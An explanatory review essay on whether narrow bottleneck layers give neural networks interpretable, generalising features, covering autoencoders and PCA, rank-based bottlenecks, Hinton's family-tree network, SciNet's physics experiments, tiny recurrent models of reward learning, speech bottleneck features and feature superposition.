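# Do Narrow Bottleneck Layers Give Neural Networks Interpretable Features That Generalise?

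## What a bottleneck layer is and what is claimed for it

A neural network is a function made of many small, similar calculations, called units, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer holds the input, the last gives the output, and any layer in between is a hidden layer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the output closer to some target. The remaining error is the loss.

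A bottleneck layer is a hidden layer that can carry less information than the layer before it, most often because it is narrower, meaning it has fewer units. In *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences*, Dawid, Arnold and colleagues (2022) argue that a large network may have far too many weights for anyone to read, but everything its output depends on must pass through the bottleneck, so a person can study just the few units there. They also expect the bottleneck to make the network keep the relevant information in the input and discard the rest. Whether it does, and whether people can understand the information it keeps, is disputed.

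Most of the argument concerns autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network whose training target is its own input. The part before the bottleneck layer is the encoder, the part after it is the decoder, and the activations in the bottleneck layer for one input are that input's code. The task sounds pointless, and with enough room it would be, since the network could simply hand each value along unchanged. An undercomplete autoencoder, whose code has fewer dimensions than the input, cannot do that in general. (An overcomplete one has more, and needs some other restriction.)

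### Three readings, one number

A factor is a quantity that varies from one example to the next and makes the measurements vary too. Suppose a water tank has three instruments. One shows the depth in metres, and the other two each show twice that number in their own units. At a depth of 4 metres, the readings are (4, 8, 8). Although there are three readings, the depth is the only factor because nothing else in the tank varies.

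An autoencoder with a single unit in the middle can exploit this. The encoder adds the first reading, twice the second and twice the third, then divides by 9 to get the code. For (4, 8, 8) that gives 36/9 = 4. The decoder multiplies the code by 1, 2 and 2, which returns (4, 8, 8) exactly. If the third instrument is slightly off and shows 8.9, the code becomes 4.2 and the reconstruction becomes (4.2, 8.4, 8.4). The network does not record the error separately but spreads it over all three readings, because one number cannot represent both the depth and the error.

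This encoder and decoder only multiply and add, so the autoencoder is linear. Mathematicians completely understand linear autoencoders, which reproduce a much older statistical method, principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the data points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first k directions define the k-dimensional subspace, or flat slice through the data, with the smallest total squared distance to the points.

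Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that a linear autoencoder with k units reaches its lowest squared error when it projects its inputs onto this subspace. They also showed that the error has no other local minimum where training could get trapped. In the tank, the subspace is the line through (1, 2, 2). Unit 1 need not line up with PCA's first direction, however, because multiplying the code by any invertible matrix leaves the output unchanged if the decoder applies the inverse. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, showed that a penalty on large weights restricts these matrices to rotations and reflections. One can then calculate PCA's directions from the decoder's weights, but they still need not belong to individual units.

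The factors underlying real data often trace curves, which a flat subspace fits badly. In *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*, Kramer (1991) used two measurements, the sine and cosine of a hidden angle, which placed the 100 data points on a circle. One-dimensional PCA left a total squared error of 27.8. A network whose only hidden layer was a single unit with a curved activation function did hardly better, at 26.4. When Kramer added a layer of four units on each side of that unit, the error dropped to 0.348. The code in this network rose steadily with the angle, though not linearly. Chen (2026) explains in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that a linear decoder can only produce outputs on a flat surface, while a nonlinear decoder can bend the surface to follow the data. Kramer's bottleneck layer had one unit in both networks, so the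 improvement came from the layers around it, which do the bending.

### Few units or few dimensions

A wide layer can also be a bottleneck. *Distributed bottlenecks for improved generalization in back-propagation networks* (Kruschke, 1989) defines a bottleneck by the rank of the layer's incoming weight matrix. Suppose a layer of N units receives its input from a layer of M units through a weight matrix W. The rank R of W is the number of independent directions in the earlier layer's activations to which W responds, and the layer is a bottleneck whenever R < M. The bottleneck is local if N = R, with few units that each carry their own dimension, and distributed if N > R, with many units sharing few dimensions.

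A layer of 200 units fed by 100 others through a matrix of rank 3 is a bottleneck, even though it is twice as wide as the layer before it. Kruschke explained this by factoring a matrix W of rank R as W = UV, where V has R rows and U has R columns. The network behaves as if an invisible layer of R linear units stood between the two real ones. If the earlier layer has M units, changes along the remaining M − R directions have no effect on later layers, so the network gives the same output for inputs that differ only in those directions.

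Kruschke preferred distributed bottlenecks because nobody knows in advance how many units a task needs, and training gets stuck more easily when the layer is small. With fewer units, each must also work more precisely, so a little noise or damage does more harm. His training rule keeps all the units but pushes their weights into clusters within a low-dimensional space. He left open which tasks benefit from either kind of bottleneck.

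Kramer also noted that when the bottleneck units are linear, one can multiply the weights on either side of them into a single low-rank matrix and drop the layer. Kramer held, though others now contest this, that training without the narrow layer from the start would fail because the low rank would not develop unless the architecture imposed it.

### Other restrictions under the same name

Both of Kruschke's cases limit the number of dimensions. Researchers also use "bottleneck" for other kinds of limit, and evidence about one kind does not necessarily apply to another.

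Limiting the number of units in a layer does little to limit the information it can carry. An activation is a real number, so with enough decimal places a single unit could hold all three tank readings by interleaving their digits. A strict limit on information requires something else, such as noise in the code or coarse rounding, which removes the fine digits whatever the layer's width. The information bottleneck objective also restricts information rather than width, by training a code to predict the target while penalising the information it retains about the input.

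A sparse autoencoder limits how many units of its code can be active for any one input. The code might have ten thousand units, many more than the input has dimensions, but only a few dozen can be active at once. Because different inputs use different units, the layer can still represent a great deal.

The term "bottleneck layer" usually refers to a layer with few units, but labels can also restrict a layer. In a concept bottleneck model, the units of one layer are trained to predict concepts that people have named, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph, and the model's final prediction has to pass through those units. People fix the units' intended meanings before training, and the layer need not be especially narrow.

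### Small, readable, general

Advocates of bottleneck layers tend to conflate three claims: that the code is small, that its units are interpretable, and that it works on new data. The architecture guarantees only that the code is small.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in a layer's activations. It is interpretable when a person can state its meaning and confirm it by a prediction or an intervention. In the tank example, one could add a metre of water and check that the code goes up by one. This is harder when nobody knows what the factor is. Dawid and colleagues, who favour the method, concede that an autoencoder's code does not show which physical quantity matters, and that physicists can only compare the code with quantities they already suspect are relevant.

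A small, accurate code can still have units that don't each correspond to a single property of the data. Kramer simulated 25 batches of a chemical reaction, each described by 100 measurements, in which only the starting temperature and the level of an impurity varied. A two-unit code had a squared error of 1.32, compared with 25.7 for PCA with two components. It also preserved the layout of the batches, keeping those with similar conditions close together. But the layout was rotated, so each unit represented a combination of temperature and impurity level.

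An autoencoder can also reconstruct new data more accurately than another while missing a factor that the other finds. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analysed data with two underlying factors that depend on each other without being correlated. PCA uses only correlations and detects just one of the factors. A linear autoencoder with one unit has the same limitation, yet it reconstructs unseen data better than a nonlinear autoencoder with one unit, which does pick up the second factor. Choosing between them by test loss would therefore favour the one that misses a factor. Even the nonlinear unit does not isolate the second factor, since its single set of weights aligns partly with both. Its success also depends on the activation function. Within the training time that the analysis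 covers, a unit with the common S-shaped tanh curve can find the second factor if it is related to the cube of the first, but misses it if the relation is to the square.

"New data" can mean more examples of the same kind, such as tomorrow's readings from the same tank at depths within the usual range, or out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source or from changed conditions. For example, suppose the third instrument breaks at a depth of 4 and shows −1. The encoder turns (4, 8, −1) into a code of 2, and the decoder reports (2, 4, 4), which are plausible readings for a tank at half the true depth. Baldi and Hornik showed that in the linear case, the error on a new input is exactly its distance from the subspace. Readings from a tank ten times deeper than any in training still lie on the line, so a linear network reconstructs them correctly, but a nonlinear encoder fitted to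 shallow tanks is not guaranteed to do so. Larochelle teaches in *Undercomplete vs overcomplete hidden layer* that a narrow layer yields good features for the training distribution and bad ones for other types of input.

The older argument that a narrow layer should help a network do well on data of the same kind is that it leaves the network less freedom. Kruschke collected the versions then in circulation, which held that fewer units make for smoother functions, discard dimensions that matter little for the error, and reduce the number of different functions that agree with the training examples. All three assume that networks fail on new cases because they have too much freedom.

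That assumption is less secure for modern networks, which are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters (weights and constants) to fit the training set exactly in many different ways. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, uses the simplest criterion, more parameters than data points. A network with a narrow layer can still meet this criterion. Kramer's reactor network, which had a single bottleneck unit, had 1,325 parameters for a data set of 2,500 numbers. By his formula, twelve units in each of the layers around the bottleneck would have raised the count to 2,549. Kramer advised users to keep the number of parameters well below the number of data values, for fear that the network would learn the noise.

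The discovery of double descent upset this sort of advice. As a model grows, its error on test data first falls, then rises to a peak near the size at which the model can only just fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. *Understanding the double descent curve in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Belkin and colleagues with proposing the curve, though *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* traces the behaviour to work in statistical mechanics in the 1990s. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the fit in linear regression varies greatly with the training sample near the peak, while far beyond it gradient descent started near zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Even so, a larger model is not always better, and *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks* (2022) explains why a suitable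 penalty during training can remove the peak. Removing units may therefore help or hurt, depending on where the network is on the curve.

### Four views

The oldest view is that squeezing data through a narrow layer makes a network discover the few factors behind the data, in a form that people can inspect and that carries over to new cases. Some interpretability researchers argue instead that a layer with too few dimensions for its features represents them in overlapping directions, which they call superposition. They say this makes the layer's units harder to interpret. Another group holds that wide networks learn simple, low-dimensional structure through ordinary training, without a narrow layer. The last view is that a layer's width cannot determine what its units mean, because many different codes of the same size work equally well, and that meaning has to come from some further constraint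 on the data, the training or the labels.

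## The view that a narrow layer makes a network find the factors behind its data

The clearest early example of what this view describes is a network that learned two family trees. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) drew an English tree and an Italian tree of the same shape, with twelve people in each. The trees gave 104 facts, each using one of twelve relationship words such as *father* or *niece*. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and *aunt*, and had to turn on the output units for the right people, in this case Margaret and Jennifer.

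Hinton gave each person a separate input unit so that the inputs would contain no information about similarities between people. The unit was on for that person and off for everyone else, so Colin's input was no more like his sister Charlotte's than like an Italian grandmother's. The 24 person units fed a layer of six units, and the twelve relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person.

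After the network had made 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, Hinton used the incoming weights of the six person units to interpret what each one represented. Unit 1 distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the other units did not encode that distinction, so each English person had almost the same code as their Italian counterpart. Unit 2 encoded generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the inputs or the targets.

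Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky explain in their lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word* that the properties are useful because simple rules connect them. If a person belongs to the third generation and the relationship is one generation up, the answer must be someone in the second. One such rule covers many facts in both families.

The code for each person left out their sex. Hinton attributed this to the relationship, which already determines the sex of the answer: an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relationship units only predicted that sex. He thought that a word like *spouse*, which leaves the sex open, would have created more pressure to encode the sex of the first person. So the code held what the network needed to answer the questions, which can differ from the factors behind the data.

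Hinton held back four facts for testing, then trained and tested the network twice from different random starting weights. It got all four right in one run and three in the other. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes the same network but mentions only the perfect score. Eight test answers are not many, but someone guessing among 24 people would rarely get even one right. Direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have favoured wrong answers, because during training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

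It is harder to say how much the narrow layer contributed, because Hinton reported results for only one layout, which he called somewhat arbitrary. The narrow layer alone did not rule out arbitrary codes, since six on-or-off units can form 64 patterns and there were only 24 people. The rest of the network made arbitrary codes a poor solution. Its twelve central units were too few to devote one to each of the 100 facts, so it needed rules that cover many facts, and such rules only work if the codes express the properties that the rules use.

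Hinton also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. The network had reached negligible error after 573 passes without this weight decay. After much longer training with weight decay, the size of each remaining weight showed how much that weight helped to reduce the error. Part of the code's readability may therefore come from the weight decay, which works at any layer width.

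### Smoother, flatter, fewer

The three reasons that Kruschke collected explain why a network like Hinton's might do better on the missing facts than a wider one.

Fewer units should give a smoother function, an argument Kruschke took from Wieland and Leighton. They treated learning as fitting a curve through the training examples, and a curve with fewer bends is less likely to swing up and down between those examples.

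A narrow layer also discards the directions that matter least for the error, so the network's output does not change along them. In the family network, a unit that does not encode nationality has the same activation for Colin and for Alfonso, his Italian counterpart. Anything the network learns about Colin through that unit also applies to Alfonso.

The last reason, which Kruschke credited to Wittner and colleagues, is that removing units from a layer rules out some of the functions that fit the training set. There are usually a huge number of these functions, and they give different outputs for other inputs. If Hinton's person layer had been wide enough to keep a separate unit for each person, the network could have learned the English facts and the Italian facts with no connection between them. According to Wittner and colleagues, the alternative to removing units is a huge training set.

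Kruschke distinguished the rank of a layer's incoming weights from its number of units, a distinction missing from these arguments. A wide layer of low rank ignores as many input differences as a narrow layer of the same rank, but its extra units allow more bumps in the function over the remaining differences. His training rule clustered the weights, which reduces the number of effectively distinct units.

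All three reasons concern errors on new examples. None implies that the surviving directions will match factors a person could name, let alone that each factor will get its own unit. Kruschke claimed only that bottlenecks help in at least some cases, and he allowed that other constraints might have the same effect. He also worried that training gets stuck, but Rumelhart and colleagues had met this problem only in networks with just enough connections for their task, and adding a few more let training get past it.

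### Pendulums, qubits and planets

Physics is a stricter test than family trees because physicists already know which quantities a good description should contain. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network would find the same quantities from measurements alone. Their network, SciNet, resembles an autoencoder, but its decoder receives a question along with the code and answers it instead of reproducing the input. The code therefore only needs to hold the information needed to answer the questions.

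In one experiment, a network received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds and predicted where the pendulum would be at a given time within the first ten. The simulated pendulums differed only in the spring constant, which determines the frequency, and the damping factor, which determines how quickly the swing dies away. The narrow layer had three units. After training on 95,000 examples, one unit followed the damping factor almost linearly and hardly responded to the spring constant. Another followed the spring constant in the same way, and the third stayed nearly constant. On unseen pendulums, the typical error was below 2% of the starting amplitude.

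Narrowness cannot explain why one unit is idle and each of the other two encodes a single factor, because three units have room for two factors in any number of mixtures. Iten and colleagues added a penalty from the β-VAE, a type of autoencoder that puts noise in the code and penalises the information that gets through. The penalty favours units that vary independently, and Iten and colleagues acknowledge that it encourages the network to leave a superfluous unit constant.

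Iten and colleagues also drew the spring constant and the damping independently for each pendulum. If stiff pendulums had tended to be heavily damped, independent units would no longer have matched the two physical quantities. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that their codes match the textbook quantities on the assumption of uncorrelated sampling, and that separating correlated factors will take further criteria.

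Their collision experiment comes closer to testing narrowness by itself, because the code had a single unit and they set the penalty to zero. A free particle strikes another particle that is fixed to a rotating rod. The encoder received noisy positions of both particles before the collision. The question gave the free particle's path after the collision and asked where the rotating particle would be at a given time. The only number the network needs from before the collision is the total angular momentum, which the collision does not change. The code unit followed it closely, and the typical error was below 4% of the rod's length. However, a code with one unit cannot mix factors across units, and the result depended much on the choice of question, which made angular momentum the only quantity the code needed to keep.

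The qubit experiments showed how many units the code needed. A qubit is the simplest quantum system, and describing a pure state of n qubits takes 2 × 2ⁿ − 2 real numbers, so two for one qubit and six for two. The encoder received the outcome probabilities of a fixed set of measurements, and the network had to predict the probability for another measurement. Iten and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of code units, three times each, and kept the run with the lowest test error. The error dropped when the code reached two units for one qubit and six for two. When the fixed measurements were not enough to determine the state, the error stayed high however many units the code had.

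The single-qubit error fell slightly further with a third unit. Any two-number description of a qubit includes an angle that wraps around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours, but a single unit has to place them at opposite ends of its range. Neural networks of this kind compute continuous functions, so they cannot jump from one end to the other. Iten and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens between six and seven units for two qubits, and concede that it makes the codes hard to interpret in detail. The experiment showed how many factors there were but not what any unit meant.

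They also proved that if n independent quantities can be recovered smoothly from the answers, a smooth decoder needs a code of at least n units to answer every question correctly. Without the smoothness condition, one unit would always be enough, because a single number can hold several quantities, such as all three readings from a water tank. The theorem does not establish what each unit represents.

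SciNet's planetary experiment looks most like a discovery. The network took the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and predicted them for the following weeks. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime, with circular orbits for both planets. After training, the two code units held linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the data contained only angles seen from Earth. The typical prediction error was below 0.4% of a full circle.

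But two numbers went in, and the code had two units, so the code layer had no need to discard anything. The change of viewpoint came from a restriction on time. Iten and colleagues allowed the code to change from one week to the next only by adding a constant:

r(next week) = r(this week) + b

A planet on a circular orbit moves through the same angle around the Sun every week. From Earth, Mars appears to speed up, slow down and sometimes reverse, so its Earth-centred angle doesn't follow this rule of constant weekly change. Weighted sums of the Sun-centred angles follow it as well as the angles themselves do, which is presumably why the narrow layer's units held combinations of the angles rather than one planet's angle each.

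### Networks small enough to plot

In all of SciNet's experiments, the experimenters knew the right answer in advance. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) studied how animals and people learn from rewards, a question whose answer nobody knew in advance. They used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry their hidden activations from each step to the next. Everything such a network retains about the past has to fit into its hidden units, and many of their networks had between one and four units.

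The data came from eight existing datasets covering six tasks, three performed by animals and three by humans. In the simplest task, a monkey or a mouse repeatedly picks one of two options. One is rewarded more often (for example, 70% of the time against 30%), and the reward rates swap at unpredictable moments. In the two-stage tasks, each option usually leads to one of two further states, which differ in how often they bring a reward. In one version, the links between options and states can also reverse. The human tasks had more options, graded rewards or more decision points.

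Psychologists usually describe such behaviour with a few hand-written equations, which might update a value for each option after every reward. For the animal tasks, Ji-An and colleagues fitted more than 30 of these classical models. They compared each model with a network that had the same number of quantities changing from trial to trial, so a model that tracked two values was compared with a two-unit network. On trials left out of the fitting, the networks predicted behaviour better at every size. Two units were enough for the simplest task and the basic two-stage task, and four were enough for the version with reversing links. Larger networks did no better, and some did worse because there was too little data.

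A network can have the same number of dimensions as a classical model but many more adjustable parameters. A network of one or two units has 40 to 80, while the classical models have between two and ten, and Ji-An and colleagues attribute the networks' accuracy to this extra flexibility. The advantage of using so few units is that people can interpret the network.

When the network has one unit, its state is a single number that measures how strongly it favours one option over the other. Ji-An and colleagues plotted the change in this preference after each trial against the preference before it, with a separate colour for each combination of choice and reward. This plot, called a phase portrait, shows the network's whole learning rule. Researchers can also use it to decide between theories. An ideal statistician would treat a failure of option A as a success of option B and swing towards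 B. An animal that only keeps a running value for each option would drift towards indifference after repeated failures, as the network fitted to one monkey did. The curves in that network's portrait also implied that the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was, which none of the classical models had included.

A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices learned a stranger rule. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option, whereas in the usual models of forgetting it decays towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a classical model, the model predicted the monkey's choices better than models with ordinary forgetting, and nearly as well as the network. This is about as good as evidence for an interpretable feature gets, because they stated the network's rule in words and then confirmed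 it with a separate model.

The method needs a lot of data. The networks outperformed the classical models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, but the human participants had completed only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large "teacher" network on all the subjects together, then a small "student" network for each subject to match the teacher's choice probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

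That success complicates the case for narrow layers because, when data were scarce, a large network learned the regularities from many subjects, and the small network reproduced them for a single subject in a form that people could study. The small networks that best predicted human choices had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot in this way, although those with two to four units still outperformed classical models of equal dimension.

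### Noise instead of a fixed width

Ji-An and colleagues had to train networks of several sizes to find out how many units a subject's behaviour required. In *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) let training determine the number. Their disentangled recurrent network always has five units for carrying information forward, but each unit's value passes through a noisy channel. For a value z, the channel outputs a random number from a normal distribution with mean m × z and a spread set by σ. Training adjusts m and σ, and the loss includes a penalty for the information that passes through. The penalty is zero when m = 0 and σ = 1, where the output is pure noise and the unit carries no information. A useful channel ends up with m near 1 and a small σ.

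Each unit also has its own small network that updates it after every trial. Further noisy channels restrict what this network can use of the last choice, the last reward and the values of the other units. A person can then see which units are in use and what each one depends on.

Miller and colleagues first tried the method on half a million simulated trials from each of two artificial learners whose workings they knew. One learner kept a value for each of two options and updated only the value of the option it had just chosen. Training closed three of the five channels, and the two remaining units followed the two values, each changing only after the matching choice. The other learner kept an average of recent rewards and a preference between the options. Training again left two units, which matched both quantities and the dependence between them. The first unit depended on reward alone,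 like the average, and the second depended on choice, reward and the first unit, like the preference.

Miller and colleagues then fitted the networks to data from 20 rats. On unseen sessions, the networks predicted about as well as the best handmade model, and as well as an LSTM, a common recurrent network with no such restrictions. But the number of units in use depended on the weight of the penalty. For one rat, a heavy penalty left a single unit that mixed seeking rewards with repeating past choices. A lighter penalty produced a second, slower unit for repetition, and a still lighter one added a third that was even slower. The rat's behaviour was the same each time, so the number of units in use is not simply the number of factors behind it. Miller and colleagues recommend fitting several networks at several penalties and inspecting them all. They warn that the result is a hypothesis that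 may not match the mechanism in the brain.

*Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* (2025) extends the method to a harder task with hidden structure on several timescales. The network learned first from synthetic data generated by a hand-built model of human behaviour, then from the choices of 41 people who performed the task in a brain scanner. It reproduced how people learned, including how they applied the task's general scheme to new versions, and a small set of its units corresponded to the task's abstract structure. Some of that correspondence may come from the hand-built model's assumptions, which shaped the synthetic data.

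### Nine numbers for speech

Speech recognition is the most practical of these applications. Bai, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information*, trained networks to identify phones, the individual sounds of speech. The input was 286 numbers, the energies in 26 frequency bands over eleven successive slices of a recording. It passed through a layer of 512 units, a bottleneck of nine and another layer of 512 to reach 49 outputs, one for each phone. In a conventional speech recogniser, the nine bottleneck activations can replace the usual description of the sound, which is 39 numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients that a fixed formula calculates from the recording.

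According to Bai and colleagues, the nine learned numbers gave better phone recognition than the 39 standard ones. Other accounts from the same group are more cautious. Weber, Bai and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of Low Dimensional Neural Network Bottleneck Features*, call the accuracy of low-dimensional features similar to that of the standard ones, and Bai (2018), in *Speech analysis using very low-dimensional bottleneck features and phone-class dependent neural networks*, calls it comparable. Matching the standard features with less than a quarter as many numbers would still be impressive. But the network was trained on phone labels, which the standard formula does not use, so the comparison does not show that the narrow layer was responsible for the accuracy.

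To see what such a code contains, Bai and colleagues narrowed the bottleneck to two units and plotted the phones directly. The vowels were arranged much like the chart that phoneticians draw from the two main resonances of the vocal tract. Vowels made with a low tongue were at the top and those made with a high tongue at the bottom, with front vowels on the left and back vowels on the right. Weber and colleagues found nearly the same chart in a three-unit code. Consonants were also ordered. For example, the voiced plosives *b*, *d* and *g* lay above their unvoiced partners *p*, *t* and *k*.

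The wide layers could also be interpreted. Bai and colleagues projected the 512-unit layers onto two dimensions chosen to separate the labelled phones. Vowels, strong fricatives such as *s*, and silence occupied the three corners of a triangle. The same triangle appeared in every hidden layer wider than about 30 units.

The successes in physics and in reward learning come from domains with few factors. Iten and colleagues varied two properties of their pendulum and fixed its mass, amplitude and starting phase. Ji-An and colleagues remark that reward-learning tasks as simple as theirs, with two options and one choice point, should produce low-dimensional behaviour. Their unseen trials also came from the same animals as the training trials, so the new cases resembled the old ones. In these conditions, a narrow layer can still have enough units for every factor that matters.

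The two-unit speech network was in a different position because it had to tell 49 phones apart. The meaning of its axes varied between categories of phone. Height on the plot stood for tongue position among the vowels and for voicing among the plosives. From left to right, the vowels ran from the front of the mouth to the back, but the plosives ran from the teeth to the soft palate and then to the lips. Bai and colleagues concluded that an interpretation of the axes for one category does not apply to the others, and that the code is more like several small maps joined together.

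## The view that a narrow layer mixes features together

The two-unit speech network reused its axes for different categories of phone. Some interpretability researchers expect features to share units like this in narrow layers generally. In their view, a network can represent more useful features than it has units by putting them in superposition, along overlapping directions. Later layers can still tell most of the features apart, but a person looking at any one unit sees several of them at once.

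### Two features in one unit

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one unit. Let f₁ be 1 when a text is in French and f₂ be 1 when it mentions a dog, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose that each is present in 5% of texts, independently of the other. The encoder subtracts one from the other:

h = f₁ − f₂

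The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A French text with no dog in it gives h = 1, and the decoder correctly outputs (1, 0). A German text about a dog gives h = −1 and the output (0, 1), and a text with neither feature gives h = 0 and the output (0, 0). The decoder fails only on French texts about dogs, where h = 1 − 1 = 0 and it outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, 1). This is an example of interference, in which one feature distorts the estimate of another. Here it affects 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of texts.

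The alternative is to give the unit to f₁ alone and always report f₂ as absent, which is wrong for 5% of texts. The average squared error, summed over the two features, is then 0.05, compared with 0.005 when they share the unit. Sharing wins as long as each feature is present in fewer than half of the texts. (If the decoder guesses the average value for the missing feature instead of zero, sharing wins below a third.)

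The ReLU is essential because a linear decoder cannot respond to positive values of h and ignore negative ones. The dog feature, f₂, therefore always disturbs a linear estimate of the French feature, f₁. The best such estimate is 0.05 + h/2, which is 0.55 when only f₁ is present and −0.45 when only f₂ is. Linear decoding leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder leaves about 5% unexplained at these frequencies, and less as the features become rarer. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that a researcher who looks for a feature with a linear readout and gets a poor score cannot conclude that the feature is missing.

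### What training does when features are rare

Nobody has to design such a code by hand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small autoencoders on artificial data and found that they arrived at overlapping codes by themselves. Each input was a list of n feature values. A value was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had m hidden units, fewer than n, and used the same weight matrix W to encode and decode:

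h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The loss was the squared reconstruction error, with feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ, because some features matter more than others for any real task.

Without the ReLU, the loss comes down to two competing sums:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum falls when the network represents more features, and the second, taken over pairs of different features, rises when their directions overlap. A linear network gains nothing by representing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones, much as PCA would.

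The ReLU changes the second sum. If only one feature is active and another feature's direction points partly the opposite way, the decoder's reading for the inactive feature is negative. The ReLU sets this reading to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A negative constant b can also cancel small positive readings. The overlap causes error when several features are active together, but this happens less often when features are sparser.

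With five features of differing importance and two hidden units, the network's solution changed in distinct stages as the features became sparser. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions, as in h = f₁ − f₂. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

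In a pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two others at 144 degrees. If one feature is active with a value of 1 and all directions have length 1, the raw readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the others. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and adding a constant of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to zero. The constant would also lower the active feature's reading to 0.69, but the network makes up for this with larger weights.

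Changes between such arrangements tend to be abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one unit across many combinations of sparsity and importance. The second feature was absent, shared the unit or had the unit to itself, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In larger networks, the less important features were the first to share.

If two features tend to occur together and the layer has room for only one, the network represents their sum and ignores their difference. In an experiment with three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the six features formed a hexagon when they were very sparse, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became less sparse, one pair after another merged, until the solution was equivalent to PCA.

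### Why single units become hard to read

The hidden layer in the first toy model has no activation function, so its features need not line up with individual units even when their directions do not overlap. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which makes features more likely to line up with units. For each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five units and examined the one with the lowest loss.

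When each feature was active at least half the time, each unit was monosemantic, meaning that it responded to only one feature. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important still had one unit each, but the next three shared the remaining two units. When features were active less than about 8% of the time, every unit was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several features. Below about 4%, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so if all ten features have different pairs, every unit responds to four unrelated features.

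These networks only had to store and return their inputs. To test whether mixed units could also do calculations, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it would cover only 20 features. The network used each unit for a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, it covered more features by using each unit for many of them.

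Whether a narrow layer mixes features together can depend on the loss function as well as the width. Shi and colleagues trace a dispute that began when Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to 100 sparse features. The network outperformed one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that each unit was handling more than one feature. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that a random projection in the design had mixed the inputs into the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. On a version of the task without the mixing, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that training with squared error produced a network that handled half the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors more, each feature used five to seven units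 and each unit handled ten to twelve features.

Superposition may also make a network easier to fool. When features overlap, a small change in one can disturb the reading of another, and an attacker can combine many such changes. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks as superposition formed, and that vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how far this explains similar weaknesses in real networks.

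### How many units the features need

How narrow a layer can be before features become unrecoverable depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues compare the widths that guarantee recovery when at most k of d possible features are active at once.

Garg and colleagues (2026) showed that a width of order k² log d is enough for a single linear map to read every combination of k active features, out of d in total, to within a fixed error. They also showed that the dependence on k cannot be much better than quadratic. For suitable encoders, such as random ones, a decoder that searches for a sparse set of feature values that would produce the observed code can recover the values exactly with a width of order k log(d/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width that the linear map needs, but only about doubles the width needed for the sparse search.

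Both formulas leave out constant factors, so neither gives an exact number of units. But they depend on the total number of features only through a logarithm, so a slightly wider layer has room for many more rare features as long as the number active at once does not increase. There is no general formula of this kind for a ReLU decoder, whose success depends on the data.

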